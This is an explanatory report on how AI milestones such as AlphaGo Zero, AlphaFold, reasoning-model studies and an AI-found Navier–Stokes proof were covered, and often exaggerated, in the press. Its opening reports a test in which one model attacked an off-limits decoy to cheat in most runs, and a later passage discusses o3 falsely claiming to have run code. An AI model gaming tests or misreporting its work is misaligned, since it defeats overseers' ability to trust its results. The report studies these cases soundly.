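OpenAI's system card describes a cleaner test for telling honest success from cheating. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text. For some of the hardest exercises, the researchers planted a decoy string in the test's own infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. (The launch announcement says 48%.) Astra never did,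 and it solved the real exercise in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it didn't train on decoys like these but does penalize cheating on other tasks, so this is some evidence that the penalty carries over. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two planted services.

### Do the models simply lie?

Language models' answers are connected to the facts, though some coverage could suggest otherwise, such as BGR's statement that o3 and o4-mini "can't prevent themselves from inventing facts". A model whose answers had nothing to do with the facts would not get 59% of questions about people right, let alone 79% of the questions on a test as hard as AA-Omniscience. As an earlier section described, researchers have also found a small set of units inside a language model that predict whether its answer will be correct. The network contains information about its own reliability even when that information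 doesn't affect its answer.

"Lie" is a stronger word than "error" because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. The Transluce result doesn't establish that o3 did this. If o3 had no record of how it had produced a number, its story about the laptop was an invention that filled the gap, and the testers could see only the story. Nobody can conclude from this case that no model lies. The sentence "o3 falsely said it had run code" is accurate and already alarming.

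Reasoning models also vary in how well they judge whether other people are telling the truth. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half deceptive, under three instructions. In the main comparison, the models without reasoning training called 71% of the reviews honest and the reasoning models 59%. With the most effective instruction, o3 classified 74.5% correctly. But R1, under a neutral instruction, called 92.5% of the reviews honest and was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance and no better than DeepSeek's model without reasoning training. This evidence is indirect, because spotting a fake review isn't the same skill as answering truthfully, but it does count against any blanket claim about how reasoning models handle truth.

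### Where a wrong answer can't pass

In formal mathematics, the reward can come very close to measuring truth. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies that every step of a proof, written in a strict formal language, follows from the rules. A proof with a false step fails, however persuasive it sounds. DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 mathematics program, by rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. Guessing helps far less there than with a three-digit competition answer, because a lucky guess would have to be an entire valid proof.

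A reward based on proof checking can still have gaps. Lean accepts an unfinished proof with only a warning if it contains the placeholder "sorry", so a training setup that ignored the warning would reward unfinished proofs. The checker also can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so it will accept a correct proof of a slightly wrong statement. When a company announces that a computer has verified its model's proof of a famous problem, the logic is almost certainly sound, but a reporter can still ask who compared the formal statement with the original problem.

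## What did reporters expect these milestones to lead to, and what followed?

On October 18, 2017, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* (Engelking, 2017), in Discover magazine, predicted that such a program could reach superhuman level in "rule-based tasks where an outcome is known: investing, insurance claims, medical diagnosis". DeepMind had encouraged such forecasts in its own announcement, giving protein folding, energy use and new materials as examples. Some of the promised results followed, though often through a different method from the one reported. Several forecasts of what AI would not do have proved even less accurate.

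### Medicine, energy and general intelligence

Engelking saw that Go is a confined problem with rules and a clear end, but misjudged which other problems resemble it. AlphaGo Zero could try any move and use the rules to work out what followed. Hospital records show only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose, and no hospital will let an untrained program try other treatments on 4.9 million patients. Tesauro had warned in 1995 of a similar problem in investing, where a program has only one market history to learn from.

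Diagnosis is easier because a specialist can label a scan with the right answer, but that makes it well suited to supervised learning. In 2018 DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system that learned from scans labeled by experts and matched leading specialists at deciding how urgently to refer patients with eye disease. Language models now answer medical questions too, and reinforcement learning is one stage in their training, so the forecast has partly come true, though indirectly.

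The energy forecasts were based on a real success. In July 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy Google used for cooling data centers by up to 40%. That figure applied only to cooling, not the whole electricity bill, and the software again relied on supervised learning, with networks trained on sensor records to predict efficiency. The following March, Hassabis told the Financial Times that DeepMind was talking to National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, and hoped to save a tenth of the country's energy through better management alone. The talks ended without a deal. Reinforcement learning was eventually used for cooling, and in 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites.

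Engelking proposed a fairly good test of general intelligence: can one program play Go, write a novel, drive a car and pick out the best tomato in the shop? "Not yet", the article concluded, "but it's a step closer." Language models have since come closest to that breadth, and can at least attempt the novel. They gained it through pretraining on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero was famous for learning without human examples.

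### What did descend from AlphaGo

In November 2026, Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, listed the later systems that use AlphaGo's methods and some that share only the "Alpha" in its name.

| System | Task | Does it descend from AlphaGo's method? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Compressing video at YouTube | Yes, with a gain of about 4% |
| MuZero | Allocating memory on a chip | Yes, with a gain of about 4% |
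| AlphaChip | Laying out the parts of a chip | Yes |
| AlphaTensor | Finding faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) | Yes |
| AlphaDev | Finding faster sorting routines | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Olympiad mathematics | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | No |
| AlphaCode | Solving programming contest problems | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Improving computer code | No |

Dean puts the gains from the specialized systems at 5–30%, though a percentage means little for AlphaProof, which either proves a statement or doesn't.

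In each successful case, people turned the problem into a game with an exact score. AlphaTensor is the clearest example. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. DeepMind's researchers represented the task as a block of numbers. On each turn the agent subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and it wins when only zeros remain. Each turn corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game means a faster algorithm. AlphaTensor found a 47-turn game, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the claim that it "breaks a 50-year-old record" needed that condition.

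Video compression was harder to turn into a game because it has no winner, so the researchers counted it as a win when the agent did better than its own earlier attempts. This produced the 4% saving, which is a lot of data at YouTube's scale, but few newspapers would lead with a figure that small. AlphaDev's gains look large or small depending on which figure a reporter picks. Its routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster.

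Hassabis agrees that AlphaProof belongs on the list and calls it the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. He also includes AlphaEvolve, because it searches through possible programs as AlphaGo searched through moves. Both systems do search, but AlphaEvolve uses a different method. Language models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions go forward to the next round. The scores aren't used to train the language models.

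### AlphaFold

A Taiwanese report by 吳 mistakenly traced AlphaFold to AlphaGo's self-play, though DeepMind did start out with that approach.

Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, describes Hassabis walking through Seoul with Silver during the match with Lee and telling him that they could now solve protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the problem is to predict from their order what shape the chain will fold into. The team was first inclined to use deep reinforcement learning, as it had for Go. But a protein has even more possible shapes than Go has moves, and a program that folds proteins has no opponent. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. The team soon found that supervised learning was a simpler way to make progress.

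The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives the first AlphaFold's training set as 29,427 structures. That version's network predicted the distances between parts of the protein chain, and a conventional algorithm then searched for a shape that fitted them. Some coverage at the time was quite accurate. The Register's *DeepMind quits playing games with AI, ups the protein stakes* (2018) had a headline with the right idea, and Andrew Senior, the team's lead, explained to its reporter how researchers adapt the known structure of a similar protein.

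The version that made AlphaFold famous was a complete redesign. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. It also reports that the network could reach high accuracy "using only supervised learning" on the archive's structures.

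The researchers also had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the real structures. This improved accuracy considerably. The step looks a little like self-teaching, but the new network was learning to reproduce examples, some of which another network had made. It isn't self-play, since there was no winning or losing and no reward.

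Reinforcement learning got credit for AlphaFold partly by association. In a conversation that Mind Matters (2021) published a few weeks after the news, the engineer Robert J. Marks reasoned that DeepMind was famous for reinforcement learning, that it had won at Go, and that "Protein folding is a game." He meant Foldit, an online puzzle in which volunteers fold proteins for points. Foldit did inspire Hassabis, according to Kahn, but DeepMind didn't use it to train AlphaFold. AlphaGo and AlphaFold also shared people, including Silver, who co-wrote the AlphaFold paper. In his anniversary article, Hassabis tells the AlphaFold story and then writes that DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's approach to "many *other* areas" (emphasis added), so a reporter could easily take AlphaFold for the first of them.

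The error hides an enormous amount of human work. Kahn cites an estimate of about $120,000 and a year of effort to determine one structure by X-ray crystallography, the main experimental method. For the 170,000 structures in the archive, that comes to

$$170{,}000 \times \$120{,}000 \approx \$20 \text{ billion}$$

The figure is crude, since costs vary and laboratories also used other methods. Still, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued on the Japanese site ASCII.jp that the archive made AlphaFold possible and that other fields will struggle to build anything like it. A reader who believes the self-play account would instead conclude that any science can have a system like AlphaFold once a program has practiced enough.

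### "Ten more years" and "only a game"

Forecasts about Go itself were too cautious. In 1997, after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired that a computer win might take ten years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui seventeen months later.

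Both forecasts were defensible. Coulom was extrapolating from programs that still needed a head start of several stones against professionals. Wired also printed his remark that he didn't like making predictions, which most later accounts omit. 吳 writes that academics generally expected to wait at least another decade, and Hassabis writes that the win came ten years before "many experts" thought possible. DeepMind benefits when a hedged guess is retold as a consensus that the company overturned.

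Dismissing the result as only a game was a subtler error. Kahn wrote in 2020 that AlphaGo had had "little concrete impact" outside the worlds of Go and computer science. This was a fair description of the previous four years, but it would have been a poor forecast. The video compression, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev results came between 2022 and 2023, and AlphaProof followed in 2024. Although the game itself was never going to matter much outside Go, the method of learning from an exact score has mattered a good deal wherever somebody could construct such a score.

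### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The Guardian's headline quoted the paper's phrase "complete accuracy collapse". A widely shared post on X claimed Apple had proved that such models don't reason at all. Gary Marcus, who had criticized the claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate, wrote a Guardian column about billion-dollar systems failing at puzzles a child can do.

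The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers asked for the complete list of moves, checked each move with a simulator, and made the puzzle harder by adding disks. They compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, with versions that answered without long reasoning.

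Reasoning gave no advantage on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but most coverage left this out. All the models failed on the hardest puzzles, and supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

Critics objected that some of the failures came from the test. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that listed the language model Claude Opus as its lead author. (Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.) One objection concerned the limit on output, which was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes roughly ten tokens to write, the numbers look like this:

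| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 0% |

From 13 disks upward, the output limit made it impossible for any model to pass, however well it reasoned. But the collapse that made the news came earlier, at around eight to ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. Slips explain a little of that collapse, since one in a thousand moves spoils the whole list (last column), but they would still produce a gentler decline than the researchers found. People who reran the test noticed that models also failed because they often stopped listing moves and described the method instead. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, the models wrote it.

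The objection about River Crossing was decisive, but only for some instances. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers still scored models as failing those instances. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes only 11 crossings, though it almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves. The Apple team suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river puzzles, which seems plausible and is a real criticism of the model.

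The study therefore gave decent evidence that early 2025 models were unreliable at carrying out long routine procedures without tools, and that their skill varied oddly from puzzle to puzzle. It did not show that they couldn't reason. The paper says its puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, and Marcus acknowledged in a blog post that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

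### From the olympiad to Navier–Stokes

Six weeks later, OpenAI and DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Each company's model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. A year earlier, AlphaProof and a companion program earned silver with 28 points, but people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs needed up to three days.

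OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model was answering. DeepMind cited new reinforcement learning techniques and a model that explores several lines of thought in parallel. It also said it had given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints, so a report that the model solved the problems like a contestant would have been incomplete.

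Then, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a written proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem permits that.

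Headlines on the result tended to understate it. Conover (2026) used "may" in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, though the Lean proof had made the word largely unnecessary. Kanchwala used "claims" in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with rival mathematicians who had published Lean files. OpenAI's post, dated the same day, links to its own paper and Lean files, so if the headline was true when it appeared, it was out of date within hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) was accurate. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, also correctly pointed out that the proof was not yet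 an accepted prize solution, since the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

OpenAI disclosed a lot about the scale of the search. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the main figures: the agents took about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. On this problem they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. "Solved in 88 hours" can mislead in the same way as AlphaZero's four hours of chess. Quanta Magazine puts the number of agents at 10,000, and if all of them ran throughout, they worked for

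$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours, or about 100 years}$$

Willison estimates that the tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The proof came from a stronger model that OpenAI hadn't released.

People contributed more than computing power. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of AI, including OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which was useful information about where to spend money. The company maintained that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It first conceded that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products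 had helped improve its models. It later said, according to Live Science, that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Popular AI found no evidence that the model had been trained on the private drafts.

Some people still doubted that such results were important. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, well-known critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition that experts had found the summer's mathematical breakthroughs less novel than they looked. Novelty is worth checking case by case, but the argument over Navier–Stokes is about who deserves the credit, and nobody disputes that the problem was open. A core member of the AlphaGo team wrote in ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* that language models, which predict one token after another, lack the search-based reasoning that produced move 37. That is hard to maintain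 after thousands of them exchanged messages for 88 hours and found a proof that Lean accepts. Their collaboration was a kind of search, though a much looser one than AlphaGo's.

Reinforcement learning's share of the Navier–Stokes result is harder to establish. OpenAI has used it to train its reasoning models since o1, so it very probably contributed. But the figures on agents and tokens describe the work on the problem, not how the model became capable of it. To credit reinforcement learning with the proof, a reporter would need something like a comparison of the same model before and after that training, on the same problem with the same number of agents. Quanta Magazine's opening mentions the agents, the unreleased model and the Lean check, but not the training. Hassabis was less careful about the olympiad, writing that Gemini won gold with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". DeepMind's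 2025 account gives this some support, but "inspired by" could also describe almost any program that tries several ideas and keeps the best.

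## Why do the same errors recur?

Claims about a new AI system can get a little stronger at any stage between the researchers and the public, without anybody setting out to mislead. Researchers write a paper, and their company publishes a blog post about it. If the paper is going into a journal, the journal's press office sends reporters a release some days early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour. The reporters interview the researchers and write their articles, and editors add headlines. Other outlets rewrite those articles, and years later somebody makes a documentary or writes a book.

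### AlphaGo Zero, stage by stage

AlphaGo Zero is a good case because so much of its coverage is still online. It learned without human games, but people had supplied the rules of Go, the search method and much else. Silver and Hassabis published DeepMind's post on October 18, 2017. Sample (2017) reported it for the Guardian that evening in *'It's able to create knowledge itself'*. Quanta Magazine published *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) the same day, and Spitzer rewrote NPR's report for The Week in *This computer program is teaching itself how to destroy humans*.

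| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the research paper | No human data, guidance or domain knowledge "beyond game rules" |
| Title of the research paper | "without Human Knowledge" |
| DeepMind's post | "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" |
| The Guardian, second paragraph | "no human help beyond being told the rules" |
| The Guardian, line under the headline | "no human help" |
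| Quanta Magazine, headline | "Entirely on Its Own" |
| The Week, headline | "teaching itself how to destroy humans" |

The rules appear in full sentences but are missing from two headings, the researchers' title and the line under the Guardian's headline. Sample may not have written that line. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) points out that headlines are normally written by a sub-editor, who is one step further from the original research than the reporter.

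Quanta Magazine's headline also wrongly describes AlphaGo Zero as learning to learn. The program learned to play Go through a training procedure that people wrote and that it never changed.

Forecasts were also reported as facts. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the results could benefit society "if similar techniques can be applied" to problems such as protein folding. Sample wrote in the Guardian that AlphaGo Zero "is working out how proteins fold". He may have got this from an interview, since DeepMind's team did at first lean towards reinforcement learning for proteins, but AlphaGo Zero itself was a program for playing Go.

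The Guardian's story, time-stamped 18:00 on publication day, quotes DeepMind, two outside scientists and the president of the American Go Association, so Sample must have known about the paper beforehand. Embargoes give reporters time to gather such quotes. Outlets that start later often work from other people's articles. Smithsonian magazine credited its material to NPR, Agence France-Presse, the Guardian, a DeepMind press release and a YouTube video, and seems to have done no interviews of its own.

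Rewriting also adds small errors. NPR had reported that Go has $10^{170}$ possible board positions. In Spitzer's version this became "unlimited configurations", still credited to NPR. The headline is also wrong to mention "humans", since the program trained against itself and DeepMind tested it against other programs. Spitzer's version also omits Gary Marcus's objection, an important part of NPR's report.

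Documentaries and books come out last and depend heavily on the people who were there. Greg Kohs made the film *AlphaGo* (2017) with DeepMind's cooperation, so it includes scenes that no newspaper had, but the company's people also do most of the explaining.

### Exaggeration in press releases

The best measurements of where exaggeration starts come from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 news stories. It rated the strength of each claim. For example, "drinking wine is associated with cancer" is weaker than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which is weaker than "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A release or story counted as exaggerated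 if its claim was stronger than the paper's.

Between 33% and 40% of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of claim. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release accurate | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release accurate |
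|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Researchers often report such gaps as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so for claims about cause in 2011 the ratio is

$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.18/0.82} \approx 19$$

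The finding held up for causal claims and for claims drawn from animal studies, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their measure of advice was poor, because a reporter who adds "don't eat too much chocolate" to a story about chocolate isn't really exaggerating.

These studies are observational. Matt Shipman, a press officer, told National Geographic that the first study doesn't prove that press releases cause the hype. A researcher who exaggerates might do so both in the release and on the phone to reporters.

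Adams and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial with 312 releases from nine press offices. For a random subset of the releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, and the press offices could accept or refuse it. In the 2,257 news items they checked, headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time for releases that got suggestions and 52% for the rest, a small improvement. For the main claims in the articles, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Many releases in the comparison group were already cautious, which limited how much difference the suggestions could make. When releases were grouped by their final wording instead, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release did and 32% if it didn't, but that comparison is not randomized.

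The belief that exaggeration helps a press release get news coverage has some support, but less than press officers might expect. In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage with or without the suggestions, and neither British university study found a significant advantage for exaggerated releases. Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study that did find one, with exaggerated releases 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

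Reporters short of time surely take wording from releases about AI too, but Sumner and colleagues' percentages don't carry over. Universities don't usually sell what they announce, and Sumner and colleagues judged accuracy against the research paper, while warning that papers exaggerate too. By that standard, a headline announcing that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge" would count as accurate, because the phrase is in the paper's title.

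One finding suggests that including caveats in press releases could help. When a health release explained whether the study could establish cause, 20% of the resulting stories did too, compared with none when the release didn't. *Nature*'s release on R1, which Nature Asia carried, gave reporters several caveats: the model sometimes mixed languages, needed careful prompts, and had improved little on some software engineering tasks.

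### Who gets quoted

News about AI relies heavily on industry sources. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzed 399 articles from five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Business sources appeared in 64.7% of them and scientists in 29.1%. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a factsheet, examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 33% of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities.

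Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* makes clear that the 33% figure is a share of *sources*. The study was about how the press depends on press releases, but its own press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), misreported the figure as "33% of articles were based on industry sources". If ten articles each quote an executive, a professor and a politician, industry provides 33% of the sources but appears in 100% of the articles. A trade site then headlined its story *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, a judgment that a count of sources can't establish.

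University scientists aren't always independent either. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, roughly nine times as many per person as the others, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The ties may not be the cause, because companies like to hire academics who are already famous.

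Working conditions help explain why the same errors recur. Some journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they regularly wrote stories from press releases, and some at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets. One tabloid reporter described reusing material from other outlets as "basically bridging the line with stealing". Once a researcher's quote appears in one article, it is likely to appear in several more.

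AI news is not uniformly flattering. More than half of the AI articles in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between 2010 and 2021 mentioned biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or disinformation. But these risks came up less often in stories about research advances, which include most milestones, than in stories about AI in use. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The study disputes that journalists systematically hyped AI, and found instead that they presented its impact as inevitable but its direction as still uncertain.

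### Words that researchers supplied

Company sourcing helps explain why few articles challenged the claim that AlphaGo Zero needed no human knowledge, but the phrase "without human knowledge" was in a peer-reviewed paper's title before any reporter used it. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that researchers bear much of the responsibility for hype, and cites "superhuman" and "without human knowledge" as examples. (Thais attributes both to the AlphaZero paper, but the second comes from the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper.) "Superhuman" is a weak example because Thais defines hype as claims without empirical or theoretical support, and the match results gave that claim plenty of support.

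Financial incentives also encourage strong wording. According to Thais, investors expect quick returns, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work.

Technical terms that look like ordinary words cause a less obvious problem. A reporter who comes across "policy gradient" knows to ask what it means. "Reward", "thinking" and "reasoning" seem to need no explanation, so reporters use them in their everyday sense. "Tabula rasa" is an intermediate case. Reporters translated it correctly as "blank slate", and Sample concluded that because AlphaGo Zero learned from one, its talents "can now be turned to a host of real-world problems". Later in the same article, Sample explains that the program could handle only problems that a computer can simulate perfectly. DeepMind's researchers didn't publish their narrower definition of "tabula rasa" until the following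 year.

The researchers' wording seems to be the most important cause of the claim that programs taught themselves. It explains much less about why some reports left out Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap, because the organizers had announced it.

### Contests and corrections

The human-against-machine story explains why those reports left out the handicaps, which complicate a simple result. The press had help in creating that story. DeepMind staged the match with Lee, and DARPA staged the dogfights, partly because everyone understands a win. Games are also a fair way to measure progress when a report includes the conditions.

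The form is probably less common in wider AI coverage. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) examined 240 British news articles on generative AI up to the end of 2023. Words presenting it as revolutionary appeared in 63.8% of them, and words presenting it as humanlike in 14.6%. The articles were vague about benefits and more specific about concerns. The percentages are based on words about products such as ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to coverage of game-playing agents.

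Corrections do more to explain why errors last than why they start. Newsrooms readily correct facts that anyone can look up. The Florida station WJCT's online copy of an NPR story, *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels 'Without Human Knowledge'*, ends with a correction to the spelling of Garry Kasparov's first name. But the Guardian's sentence about proteins was still in a version archived 30 days after the previous one. Even when an outlet corrects its own story, it cannot correct other outlets' rewrites of it.

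Errors also persist because news coverage tends to follow events. Chuan and colleagues found that 61.2% of the articles they studied dealt with AI through a single event or example. Once the event is over, there is often no later article in which a correction would fit. The drone story was corrected promptly and prominently, probably because the official denial was itself a news event.

### What careful reporters did

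Quoting an outsider doesn't by itself test a claim. The outside scientists Sample quoted praised AlphaGo Zero and made the useful point that AI still failed at tasks people find easy, but none addressed whether the program had really learned without human help.

NPR's Merrit Kennedy asked Marcus about the central claim, which he disputed, and then put his objection to DeepMind. Kennedy reported the company's reply that it was already applying the algorithm to other problems, and added that it gave no information about how well that was going. The headline kept the doubtful phrase but put it in quotation marks, which at least marked it as a claim.

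In 2025 Science News consulted Subbarao Kambhampati, who had reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* and so already knew the evidence. Kambhampati praised DeepSeek for opening its work to review but said it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models. Science News kept that caution in its headline, writing that the look under the hood "doesn't provide all the answers".

Both reporters found someone who had the expertise to dispute the claim and no stake in it. This takes a few phone calls, and a reporter with traffic targets and an hour to write may not have time to make them.

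### A headline of the same length

Editors can fairly object that a headline has room for about ten words and that simplification is unavoidable. But a headline can leave something out without denying it. Smithsonian magazine's headline was "Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help", which denies that people helped. Changing one word fixes it:

> Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Games

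Both versions have eleven words, and the new one is one letter longer. It leaves out the rules, the search method and the hardware, but readers who learn about them later won't have to unlearn anything. "Teaches itself" can stay as a loose description of self-play. Some readers may wonder what "human games" are, but the article's first sentence can explain. Axios had trouble with the number of moves, but it did explain this in its opening sentence, writing that the program learned "without feedback from humans or data on their past plays".

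The accurate headline is a little less exciting, so an editor may worry that fewer people will click on it. The health trial is only partly reassuring, because Adams and colleagues counted the news stories that appeared, not how many people read them.

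## Did AlphaGo change government policy?

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Less than eight weeks earlier, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked Go player. Writers on China have linked the two events ever since, and call AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led them to create NASA. AlphaGo probably made Chinese leaders move faster on AI, but they had started planning before the program beat anyone famous.

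### The case for a "Sputnik moment"

The claim comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke to The New York Times when the plan came out. Quartz, which retold the Times's report, noted that the Times didn't name them and wrote that the professors thought the Go defeats had played a role in the State Council's ambitions. As advisers, they were well placed to know, but readers can't tell how much of the drafting they saw or whether the hundreds of other experts who worked on the plan would have agreed.

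The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the Go "debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. In August, an article carried by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, said the games had galvanized China's politicians. The Council on Foreign Relations later stated the "Sputnik moment" as fact. An account from Harvard's Belfer Center went furthest, attributing China's AI drive to President Xi Jinping's "personal reaction" to the champion's defeat. It presents this as a summary of a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs a venture capital fund in Beijing. Xi doesn't appear in the book's account of the matches, as excerpted by the Asia Society.

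Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) makes the fullest case that AlphaGo changed Chinese policy. Lee writes that the match in Seoul set off an AI "fever" in China overnight, that the government's plan followed within two months of Ke's last game, and that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. He is more careful than many who cite the book, and concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". The investment figure is weak evidence that investors were answering the government's call, because more than half of 2017 had passed before the plan came out. Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, also has something to gain from a story of national awakening.

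The answer also depends on which match people mean. A Star Tribune review of the book dated the Sputnik moment to May 27, 2017, the day Ke lost his last game. That loss can't have prompted the plan, because officials had decided the previous year to write it. The drafters finished their text on July 8, six weeks after the loss.

The better version of the claim that AlphaGo changed Chinese policy starts with Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calls the defeat "one turning point" and collects the best evidence for this. The year's biggest spike in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, came right after the match. In April, Chinese military thinkers attended a workshop on the match and its implications for military command. The workshop is stronger evidence than the searches because the people attending had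 some influence. It shows that officers took AlphaGo seriously, but not that civilian ministries wrote a plan because of it.

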